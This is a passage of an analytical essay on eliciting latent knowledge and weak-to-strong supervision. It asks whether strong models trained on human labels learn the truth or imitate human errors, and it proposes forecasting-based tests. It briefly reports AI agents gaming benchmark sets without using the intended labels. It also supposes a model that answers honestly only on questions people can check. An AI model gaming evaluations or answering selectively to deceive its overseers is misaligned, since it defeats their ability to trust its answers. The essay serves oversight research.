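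Optimists can reply that truth is a more natural concept than what people believe. Burns and colleagues mention John Wentworth's 2020 hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. If truth is one of these, it should be prominent in any model good enough at predicting the world. This is plausible, but what people believe is also a natural concept for a model of human text, so naturalness alone doesn't show which of the two weak supervision would elicit.

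Computing time may be a better basis for optimism. To answer a question, a human simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the evidence, while a direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation. A penalty on slow answers might therefore favor the translator. The penalty would fail if simulating the human reasoning needed for the training questions took little computation, but Christiano and colleagues find this objection less damaging than their others and cannot rule out a dataset on which the penalty would work.

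The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. One idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world barely changes. For example, a series of thieves might each put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, each faster than the last. Once a thief is fast enough to raise the screen between two frames of the video, the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", although this theft is almost identical to the one before. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence would change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change what it represents, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly and be penalized.

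These counterexamples only have to be conceivable, because the Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case and rejected any method with one plausible way to fail. Its long list of rejections is therefore weak evidence about what usually happens. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate. The center also discusses a proposal to compress the predictor's state, and predicts that the best compression would in practice resemble translation in some places and human imitation in others.

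### Human answers in the training text

Pessimists still have to explain why the students in the OpenAI experiment did not simply simulate their supervisors. Burns and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which are differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman models.

Pretraining leakage is the student models' earlier exposure to human answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely, for example, that the pretraining text contained simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of their datasets. Forum discussions and reworded test items would have a similar effect to the exact items. Nobody can have written down superhuman answers, so a model would have to acquire them some other way, and they may be harder to elicit.

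The prompting results fit this explanation. On seven of the language tasks, the team compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing five solved examples, which left the model's parameters unchanged. With correct answers in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With the weak supervisor's answers in the prompt, they matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. A model can learn almost nothing about science or ethics from five examples, so the largest models must already have been able to do these tasks and needed little more than a reminder of the format.

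Leakage might also explain the poor results on reward modelling, if the pretraining text contained fewer judgments of that sort. But the tasks differ in other ways, and Burns and colleagues list the difference in results as an open question. They also warn that the extra training that improved these results may itself have involved some leakage, because people or stronger models wrote some of the chatbot responses used in it.

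Optimists can object that leakage explains how the students learned the answers, but not why they gave those answers when the labels were different. The DINO image models, which had never seen a label, also did better than their supervisor, AlexNet. That result rules out leakage for one simple task, but not the other explanation, because nothing in DINO's training was likely to teach it about AlexNet's mistakes.

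### Errors that a model can predict

The other explanation is imitation saliency, the ease with which a model can represent and copy its supervisor's errors. GPT-4 had learned to predict human writing but not which science questions a fine-tuned GPT-2-level model would get wrong, so copying that supervisor would have meant learning a new and rather arbitrary pattern from the labels. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including when they are mistaken, so to copy human supervisors they may only need to use a pattern they already have.

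One of the optimists' best results, that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, may not hold when the supervisors are human. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when the data are limited. They point to earlier research in which neural networks had surprising difficulty reproducing each other's predictions, even with enough capacity to do so. The trend could well reverse with human errors, because models tend to get better at predicting people as they grow. Experiments that use only small models as supervisors cannot rule that out.

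An optimist might answer that a model that can predict where people go wrong probably also represents the right answer. That would make it possible to elicit the answer, but training on human labels might still not elicit it. Adding the confidence loss may not be enough either, although it helped in a simplified experiment even when errors were easy to imitate. The loss strengthens whatever the student currently predicts, including human verdicts if the student has started to predict those.

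Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade children label data for the strongest current models. This would test imitation saliency fairly directly, since the errors would be human and researchers would know the correct answers. It would not reduce leakage, because adults have written those answers down many times.

### What the theory of pretrained features adds

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 link weak-to-strong gains to what the student learned in pretraining. Pessimists can cite both, but only with care, because the results depend heavily on the papers' assumptions.

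Yao and colleagues study a model with one important direction in its data:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; I_d + \lambda v v^{\top}\big), \qquad y = f\big(v_*^{\top}x\big), \qquad \rho = |v^{\top}v_*|$$

The inputs $x$ have $d$ dimensions and vary most along the direction $v$, with $\lambda$ setting how much more. The correct answer $y$ depends only on where the input lies along another direction, $v_*$. The alignment $\rho$ is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In place of pretraining, the student runs principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, so it starts close to $v$. The weak supervisor labels the data using a direction that only roughly matches $v_*$.

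The student's success depends on how close it starts to the target $v_*$. In 10,000 dimensions, a random start typically has an overlap of about 1/100 with the target, or an angle of roughly 89 degrees. For the researchers' three example functions, the proof guarantees a favorable region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the target. In their simulations, the region extended to about 50 degrees.

The paper's upper bound on the student's final error contains the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ is the largest systematic bias that the weak labels can introduce and $\mu$ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. If the bias doubles, this term quadruples. The bound therefore allows a larger error on questions that people consistently get wrong, although the actual error may be smaller.

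On the pessimistic reading, weak supervision succeeds only when the right answer lies close to whatever dominated the pretraining data, which in human writing is likely to be human opinion. The mathematics is consistent with this reading but does not imply it. Nothing in the model makes $v$ a human belief, and the model has only one prominent direction, so it cannot show whether the student would learn the truth or what people think if the two differed. Part of the result also follows from the researchers' assumption that the target function has no linear or quadratic trend, which makes the function very hard to learn from a random start.

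The experiments on real language models have a similar limitation. Yao and colleagues used 154 snapshots of one model and 317 of another as students, each with about 7 billion parameters, and trained them with supervisors of about 1 billion. Students from roughly the first 15 snapshots of one of the models, Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Students did better when a linear probe could more easily read the concept from their snapshot, and this predicted success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did. This is good evidence that salience matters, but the only tasks were judging how helpful or harmless a chatbot's response was, and people have written a great deal about both qualities.

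Awano and Suzuki prove less about correcting a supervisor than the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" suggests. Their student cannot locate the target feature more precisely than the weak model's own error allows. It surpasses the weak model in that it keeps its abilities on other tasks, which the weak model, a specialist, never had. The proof also assumes that the weak model is already quite accurate, that almost all the training inputs come from the right region of the student's internal space, and that the target function is symmetric around zero. It covers only the first layer of the network, so it shows that the student finds the feature but not that its final answers are right. The paper helps explain how weak labels can single out something the student has partly learned. But both readings are about whether the student corrects the labels' errors about that same thing, and the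 paper gives no reason to expect that it will.

### What pessimists should expect from other tests

The pessimistic reading has a strong form and a mild form. In the strong form, elicitation fails completely once the answers aren't in what people have written. The student's answers match what people would say, however much more it has learned, and the share of the gap it recovers drops to about zero. This would happen if training generally produced human simulators.

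In the mild form of the pessimistic reading, elicitation gets gradually worse as answers move further from what people have written. Conclusions that follow from combining many published facts, such as a blogger's gender, would still be fairly easy to elicit, but conclusions that depend on concepts nobody has a word for would be much harder. This could happen if models translate in some areas and imitate in others, or if truths that no one has written about are less salient.

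The mild form seems more likely. The arguments for the human simulator show that training could produce one, and none shows that it must do so under realistic conditions. The two forms predict different results:

| Kind of test | Strong form | Mild form |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of future events | The student gives the forecasts people would give, including their shared biases. | The student beats its supervisors when similar events are well documented, and by less when they are not. |
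| Results of unfinished research | The student predicts what experts expect, even if a better prediction is present in its activations. | The student anticipates results that published findings jointly point to, but few real surprises. |
| Questions on which most people are wrong | The student repeats the popular error. | The student avoids errors that some experts have corrected in print, and tends to repeat the rest. |
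| Models trained only on old texts | The student sides with the consensus of the time. | The student picks out correct claims that a minority already defended, but rarely those that had no defenders. |
| Narrow superhuman systems, such as chess programs | Labels from human players bring out play at about human level. | Labels bring out a smaller share of the system's strength the further it is above its supervisors. |
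| Skills learned through reinforcement learning | Weak labels bring out only what people can already do. | Weak labels elicit these skills less completely than comparable knowledge from human text. |

Chess programs are the weakest test of the pessimistic reading. A program that has learned only by playing against itself has never encountered human opinions, so it has no ready-made human simulator that training could bring out. If labels from weak players brought out its full strength, that would refute the strong form of the pessimistic reading as a general claim about knowledge beyond the human record. It would not show what happens in a language model, which has learned both about the world and about what people think of it.

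## What an observation must do to separate the two readings

An observation supports the optimistic reading only if it is more probable on that reading than on the pessimistic one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable. It is the probability of the observation if the optimistic reading is right, divided by its probability if the pessimistic reading is right. Multiplying the odds someone gave the optimistic reading beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards:

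$$\frac{P(\text{optimistic}\mid\text{observation})}{P(\text{pessimistic}\mid\text{observation})}=\frac{P(\text{optimistic})}{P(\text{pessimistic})}\times\frac{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{optimistic})}{P(\text{observation}\mid\text{pessimistic})}$$

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. They describe someone who starts at even odds and considers only these two readings.

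| Observation | Probability if the optimistic reading is right | Probability if the pessimistic reading is right | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the optimistic reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student succeeds on an ordinary benchmark | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| The student succeeds on questions people get wrong | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 88% |
| The student fails on questions people get wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |

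Success on an ordinary benchmark is likely on either reading, so it barely helps to tell them apart. It would take 17 independent successes of this kind to shift belief as much as one success on questions people get wrong, and in practice the successes are not independent. If students did well on one of OpenAI's 22 language datasets because people had already written about the subject, that probably explains their success on the other 21 too.

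### What the existing benchmarks test

People supplied all the answers in OpenAI's language datasets. In some of them, such as those on the sentiment of tweets or whether an excuse is valid, the answer key records human judgment, so a perfect human simulator would get full marks, and a model that gave the right answer where the key is wrong would lose a mark. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that many benchmarks use human labels as the truth, so nobody would notice if a model overtook people on them.

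Chess puzzles are better in this respect, because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Burns and colleagues report that the GPT-4 pretraining data contained records of games by players rated 1800 or higher. The students were therefore pretrained on a lot of strong human play in the same notation as the puzzles.

The benchmarks that later work relies on have the same problem:

| Benchmark | Source of the "correct" answers | What a simulator of well-informed people would do |
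|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | Worked solutions supplied with the benchmark, against which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each step | Give the right answer |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | The benchmark's own answer key | Give the right answer, because some people know it |
| Alpaca (chatbot replies) | The majority view of four human raters | Give the right answer by definition |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT comparisons | The preference of a human rater | Match the raters as far as they are predictable |

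TruthfulQA comes closest to a useful test because its questions are designed to cover things many people get wrong. But whoever wrote the answer key had to know the right answers, so a model could do well by simulating an expert instead of a member of the public.

The Alpaca result shows how easily a model can look superhuman. ICM's labels gave better results than human labels did, but Wen and colleagues took the human labels from one rater per item and scored the models against the majority of four. A model could therefore beat human supervision just by predicting the typical opinion rather than one rater's quirks.

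For their work on automated researchers, Wen and colleagues built newer test sets from chatbot preferences, competition mathematics and programming problems. People or programs could again supply all the answers. The AI agents also found ways to score well on the mathematics and programming sets without using the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. They noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was often correct, grouped programs by the model that had written them, and ran the code to see whether it worked. A high PGR on those sets is therefore not always evidence of elicitation.

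*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* adds that standard datasets often have equal numbers of true and false items, which is rare in real problems. The researchers tested the effect of imbalance with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

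### Correct answers that the model has not read

To test a model on a question that people get wrong or cannot answer, a researcher needs the correct answer. That answer must not have been in the training text, because the model could have learned it from there.

Researchers can get such answers by asking about something that nobody knew when the model finished training, then scoring the model's answer once the facts are known. They can also withhold information, as Cunningham suggests for image recognition, where benchmarks usually treat whatever people see in a photograph as the truth. A researcher could photograph a dog and blur the picture until nobody can tell what it shows. The researcher would still know that it shows a dog, and a model trained only on human labels might recognize it better than people do.

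Even if the answer is removed from the training text, a simulator of a well-informed person could still reach it by following a published argument that leads straight to it. Researchers therefore need to know what experts would say with the same information. If hurried crowd workers get a question wrong but experts don't, a correct answer from the model shows only that it can imitate someone better informed.

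### Errors that people share

A student can also beat all its human teachers by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose many people each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among three of them would be right 78% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven would be right 92%.

A student can get the same benefit from one label per question if it can detect what the questions have in common. Since 70% of the labels are right, it fits them best by giving each correct answer a probability of 0.7. If it then always picks the more probable answer, it is right every time. This makes it more accurate than every labeler, even though it has no information that the labelers jointly lacked.

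Shared errors limit this effect. Suppose all the labelers are wrong about the same 20% of the questions, and each labeler gets 87.5% of the others right. Each labeler's accuracy is still 70%, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But averaging can now raise the student's accuracy only to 80%, because it can't correct errors that all the labelers share. A student at 78% would beat every labeler by eight percentage points and still provide no evidence for the optimistic reading.

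Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated the averaging effect in chess. They trained small language models on records of human games, without the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when the researchers made them almost always choose the move to which they assigned the highest probability. This works like a majority vote, because weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on a good move. The researchers also proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that exactly reproduces the players' mixture of moves cannot beat the best of them.

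A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its training games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise makes uncorrelated errors a condition for this kind of improvement.

Averaging is one of five ways in which, according to Cunningham, an imitator can surpass the people it imitates:

| Source of the advantage | Example | Do people already have the knowledge? |
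|---|---|---|
| Less noise | The model consistently gives the average answer. | Yes, as a group |
| Specialization | It answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. | Yes, some person knows each answer |
| Interpolation | It translates between two languages that no one person speaks. | They have the parts, but nobody has combined them |
| Better priors (assumptions about what patterns to expect) | It finds a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. | No |
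| Tacit knowledge | It learns from people's ratings what makes a text persuasive, then writes a more persuasive one. | They use it but cannot explain it |

A pessimist can accept the first two, and a supporter of the mild form can also accept interpolation. The clearest evidence for the optimistic reading would come from better priors, but Cunningham knew of no clear-cut example in a language model when he wrote the essay. His strictest standard for superhuman performance is the most relevant here. It compares the model on each question with the person who answers that question best, so averaging and specialization cannot meet it.

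Shared errors may also be easy for the student to copy. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating the weak supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the confidence-loss results varied a lot between tasks. Human errors will probably be harder to copy than these, but using random errors in their place would make the test unrealistically easy.

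Researchers therefore need several people to answer each question. In the example with shared errors, a third of any one person's mistakes are slips that most other people would correct. If researchers selected the questions that a single labeler got wrong, a student could do well on many of them by averaging alone.

### Telling failed elicitation from ignorance

When a student model repeats a popular error, it may be simulating people or it may not know the right answer. An exercise from a beginner's Ancient Greek textbook shows how hard it can be to tell which. Filan (2026), in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, asked people who knew no Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to fill in the blanks without a mistake. They could give the model every Greek textbook ever written, but could not use their own knowledge to check its answers. Filan, who had been studying Greek for a week, could see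 that the model's usual answers were wrong, and found that it could correct them when given fairly specific hints.

Nobody succeeded with that model. One researcher spent about $100 running it with extra rounds of review. Another entrant used other copies of Claude to check an answer, and they wrongly marked it correct.

The mistakes were in the accents, which in Ancient Greek change with the neighboring words. But Opus 4.6 got all the accents right when it translated an English version of the passage back into Greek, so it evidently knew the rules but did not apply them to the exercise. Possibly the exercise led it to write like an English speaker learning Greek, for whom these accents are hard. Its successor, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on the first attempt when it could reason before answering.

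This knowledge came from human textbooks, so the challenge does not favor either reading. But without the translation, it would have seemed obvious that Opus 4.6 did not know the rules. A researcher who asked only one question about an unsolved scientific problem could make the same mistake.

Failures are much less informative if the model might not know the answers. In the illustration above, which assumed that it did, the student's failure on questions people get wrong lowered belief in the optimistic reading from 50% to 25%. If there is only a 50% chance that the model knows the answers, and it cannot succeed without knowing them, the probability of failure rises to 0.65 on the optimistic reading and 0.95 on the pessimistic one. Failure then lowers belief only to 41%. Success would still raise it to 88%, because success would also show that the model knew the answers.

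A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has the relevant knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges* describes a test that mixed math solutions with political value judgments, such as typical liberal or conservative claims, which have no objectively correct answer. The unsupervised methods and those trained on easier questions produced about as much confidence on the political claims as on the math.

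Training a copy of the model on correct labels, as researchers do to measure the strong ceiling, provides better evidence. But this training can teach the model something new as well as elicit what it already knows. This matters less if a few labels are enough, or if the test questions have little in common with the training questions beyond the task itself.

Researchers can also look for the knowledge in a different task, as with the Greek translation. Cunningham imagines a language model that has learned the movements of the planets from records of observations better than any astronomer has. If asked where Venus will be on June 16, the model might answer as an astronomer would. If it had to complete a record beginning "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might give the true position. A more accurate completion would show that the model had the information and was imitating astronomers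 when it answered the question. Poor results on both tasks would not prove that the model lacked the knowledge, since a third task might still elicit it.

### A three-way comparison

An experiment can meet all these requirements by training three copies of the same strong model. The first, the student, learns from human labels through the elicitation method under test. The second learns from correct labels and provides the strong ceiling. The third, the imitator, learns to predict people's answers, right or wrong.

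The student and the imitator may learn from the same human labels, but researchers train the student to give true answers and the imitator to predict what people would say. They may stop the student's training early or use the confidence loss to keep it from copying the labels' errors, while they train the imitator to match people's answers as closely as possible. The imitator's answers then show how a human simulator would behave on each question.

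The researchers score all three on new questions, and keep those that most people get right apart from those that most people get wrong. These figures are again invented:

| Model | Accuracy where most people are right | Accuracy where most people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 95% | 10% |
| Strong ceiling | 95% | 70% |
| Student, if the optimistic reading is right | 94% | 60% |
| Student, if the pessimistic reading is right | 94% | 15% |

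On the questions most people get wrong, the ceiling is 60 points above the imitator. The student recovers 50 of those points (83%) in the optimistic case and 5 (8%) in the pessimistic case. These percentages are calculated like PGR, but with the imitator in place of the weak supervisor. If such questions made up only a tenth of a benchmark, the student's overall accuracy would be about 91% in the optimistic case and 86% in the pessimistic case, so a 45-point difference on those questions would become a difference of about 5 points in the overall score.

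If the strong ceiling were also near 10% on those questions, the comparison would provide little evidence about elicitation, because nothing would show that the model knew the answers. The researchers should also check how well the imitator predicts human errors. If it predicts them badly, a student can differ from it without being any closer to the truth. The test needs questions that people get right as well, since on yes-or-no questions a model that always contradicted popular opinion would be right wherever most people are wrong. The researchers should choose the questions using one group of people and confirm the errors with another, or they will include some that the first group got wrong by chance.

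The author-gender experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest existing case. It used human labels with many errors, and its strong ceiling was high enough to show that the model could do the task. But the researchers did not train an imitator or report separate results for pairs that most people get wrong.

The human labels used for comparison were also very weak. Only about 26 of the 48 in the prompt were right, when guessing would have given 24. The poor result with those labels is therefore little evidence about human supervision in general. ICM's success is better evidence, but because ICM used no human labels, its success supports unsupervised elicitation more directly than weak supervision.

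### Questions that nobody will ever be able to check

Pessimists can object that even this design covers only questions people can eventually answer, because someone has to score the results. Optimists ultimately want to rely on models in cases where no such check is possible. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that tasks people cannot evaluate will have no correct labels, and they use correct labels only to measure how well their methods work.

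If the student correctly answers a question that everyone gets wrong today, that is evidence against human simulation, even if people can confirm the answer later. On the pessimistic reading, the student says what people would say given what they know at the time, so it would get the question wrong too. This holds whether or not someone later finds the answer, because later discoveries cannot affect a model that has already finished training.

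This reply justifies running such tests, but it does not fully answer the objection. Questions that people eventually settle may be closer to existing concepts and methods than questions they never settle, and that distance matters on the mild form of the pessimistic reading. Researchers can partly address this by using questions at various distances from what people know and checking whether the student covers less of the gap as the distance grows. Burns and colleagues recommend this general approach of changing an experiment's assumptions and checking whether the results hold. A steady result over a wide range of distances would be a reason to expect the same at greater distances, but it would not prove it.

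A very capable model might also recognize which questions people will be able to check, and answer only those honestly. No test with known answers could rule this out, and *Three Concrete Challenges* explicitly sets aside models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. *Three Concrete Challenges* also warns that where correct answers are unavailable, an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. So if a method clearly fails on questions people can check, with a model that has been shown to know the answers, that would be a strong reason not to trust the method on questions they can't check.

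## Forecasts scored after the event

Unlike existing benchmarks, questions about future events have correct answers that nobody knew when the model was trained. For example, a model that finished training in June cannot have read who won an election that November. Researchers score forecasts against the events themselves, so a model is not penalized merely for disagreeing with people. Forecasting websites and prediction markets also record what people expected at the time. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Researchers can use these records to look up what a human simulator should answer, then check that answer against the outcome.

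### Scoring a probability

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probability forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an interest-rate cut an 80% chance and a rail strike a 30% chance. If the cut happens and the strike does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

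Even a perfect forecaster cannot expect to reach zero, because many events are uncertain beforehand. If an event has a true probability of $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has one of 0.22. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so real differences in skill produce small differences in score.

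### Two copies of one model

To test weak supervision, researchers would need questions that resolved after the model's pretraining, the forecasts people made beforehand, and the news available at the time. The test would then have three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the human forecasts, without showing it any outcomes. This copy is the strong student.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the outcomes. This copy provides the strong ceiling.
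3. Ask both copies about later questions, wait for the events, and compare their Brier scores with those of the human forecasters.

The test questions have to come later because one outcome can reveal another. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model that has learned who won an election has also learned who won the winning party's primary.

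Suppose the human forecasts score 0.16, the student 0.13 and the ceiling 0.12. Lower is better, so the student's improvement over its supervisors is 0.16 − 0.13, and

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{0.16-0.13}{0.16-0.12}=0.75$$

The human score should come from a combined forecast, such as the market price or the median of a group. Otherwise the student could beat its supervisors just by averaging out their individual mistakes. A third copy, the imitator from the three-way comparison, would show how well a model can score by closely imitating the crowd.

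With market prices as labels, plain fine-tuning would train the student and the imitator identically. Any difference between them would have to come from the elicitation method, and the auxiliary confidence loss suits this task poorly because it would pull a 70% forecast towards 100%, making it worse if the event really has a 70% chance. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained only on market predictions will have difficulty surpassing the market. Pessimists would expect the same, but Lee and colleagues do not support the claim with a training experiment.

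A convincing result would take many questions. By a common rule of thumb, a difference should be at least two standard errors. If researchers compared two forecasters question by question, the differences between their squared errors might have a standard deviation of 0.15. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 would then require a standard error of 0.005, which takes (0.15/0.005)² = 900 questions. In the example above, 900 questions would still leave the student's lead over people anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, so the PGR could be anything from 0.5 to 1, even if the researchers knew the ceiling exactly. Halving that range would take 3,600 questions.

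This arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent, and many are not. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that forecasts US politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023. It could guess the winner of the 2024 presidential election and base all its other answers on that guess, which would give it about an even chance of an excellent score with little skill.

### Training on what happened

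Researchers have already done the second step of this test several times. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news. For each question, the model received only information from before a cut-off date and made eight attempts, each ending in a probability. A program scored these probabilities against the outcome, and training then made the better-than-average attempts more likely. For example, if an event happened and two attempts gave it 60% and 80%, their squared errors would be 0.16 and 0.04. The average is 0.10, so training would make the second attempt more likely and the first less likely.

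On 965 questions held out of training, the model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165. 28.5% of the events happened, and a forecaster who gave each one a 28.5% chance would have scored 0.204.

Much of the gain seems to be in calibration, or how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The average mismatch roughly halved, from 0.110 to 0.057. The model improved much less at ranking events that happened above those that did not, with its score rising from 0.725 to 0.751, where guessing would give 0.5. After training, the model gave low probabilities more often, which helps when most events in the dataset do not happen.

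This complicates the proposed test because a student could learn from human forecasts that most things people ask about do not happen, and close much of the gap without its forecasts reflecting any knowledge about particular events. Researchers could control for this by adjusting the untrained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, then measuring how much the student improves on the adjusted model.

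Outcome training seems to mostly elicit what the model already knows, because the labels contain so little information. A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit, so 7,076 outcomes carry less than a kilobyte. A model can learn to be less confident from that much information, but it can hardly learn how the world works.

*Future-as-Label*, an earlier 2026 paper by the same group, reports that outcome training improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, by 27%, and that it then outperformed a model with seven times as many parameters. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) included a control in which the researchers trained copies of two models on random outcomes. Training on the real outcomes made both models 7% to 10% more accurate than the untrained versions and the random-outcome copies, so the gain did not come merely from seeing more forecasting questions.

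None of these studies tests weak supervision, because outcomes are correct labels. Training on outcomes penalizes a human simulator wherever people were wrong, so pessimists also expect this training to work.

But outcomes are noisy labels, and developers may prefer human forecasts for practical reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) demonstrated the problem with school math questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model learned from the correct answers. Another learned from answers randomly replaced with 0 or 100, where an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. After 512 examples, the first copy answered about 75% of the questions correctly and the second about 65%. A copy that learned only the answer format reached about 67.5%, so at this scale, training on the noisy labels was worse than teaching the format alone.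 Levy later added that a flaw in the training algorithm, unknown to Levy at the time, had weakened the thesis's outcome-based results.

Lee and colleagues suggest using outcomes when the training data contain many similar events, because luck then averages out, and market prices when there are few, as with presidential elections.

### The nearest experiments

A literature search in late 2026 found no study that trained a model only on weak forecasts and then scored it on outcomes, though it may have missed one. Autocast, a 2022 collection of forecasting questions, includes historical human forecasts that researchers could have used as labels.

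Levy's thesis comes closest to such a test. In it, small Qwen models learned to match the prices of 512 heavily traded markets on Polymarket, a prediction market, with the help of short news summaries. The forecasts of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. But Levy also scored the forecasts against market prices, so a model that reproduced those prices exactly would have received the best possible score. Many of the markets have presumably resolved since, and scoring the same forecasts against the outcomes would be an easy first step. It would provide only limited evidence, because Levy used only the last 128 questions for evaluation.

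Some researchers have used labels that combine human forecasts with outcomes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) presents a system that scored 0.179 when the human crowd scored 0.149. According to Lee and colleagues, its developers accepted forecasts that lay between the crowd's forecast and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, they accepted anything from 60% to 75%. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mix for company takeovers. The market's probability gets a weight of 30% when the companies announce the deal, and this weight falls to zero as the deal nears its conclusion. In both cases the outcomes influenced the labels, so a model that beat the human forecasters might have learned to do so from the outcomes.

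In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) use "weak-to-strong" to mean combining the forecasts of two weaker models, not training a strong student on them. They found a pair that matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 comparisons. This improvement comes from averaging, which is consistent with both readings.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 Polymarket questions and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model without using outcomes, relying instead on another model, GLM-5.2, to grade how well each attempt searched for evidence and reasoned from it. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the trained model scored 0.151 and the untrained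 one 0.198.

On a separate set of 126 Polymarket questions, the trained model also forecast better than its judge, GLM-5.2, scoring 0.147 to the judge's 0.174 (lower is better). The market did better than both, at 0.134. The trained model's lead over its judge looks like weak-to-strong generalization and gives optimists some encouragement, but the trained model had a tool for summarizing its research that GLM-5.2 lacked. About two-thirds of the trained model's improvement over an untrained model with the same tool came from an earlier round of training that didn't use the judge's scores. A judge can also spot a badly supported forecast without being able to make a good one, so the result may be better evidence about the usefulness of criticism than about training on flawed answers.

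### Whether models know more than the best forecasters

The proposed test needs a model that knows something its supervisors do not. Models are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. ForecastBench makes this comparison using questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, along with questions that a program generates from data such as economic statistics and share prices. Lee and colleagues report that in summer 2024, superforecasters scored 0.096, the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122.

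Two years later the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would compare on newer questions, and that estimate gets less reliable with time.

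Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this difficulty in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which its professional forecasters and AI bots compete in the same season. The table shows how the ten best bots, as a team, scored against ten professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score per question | Were the professionals significantly better? |
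|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

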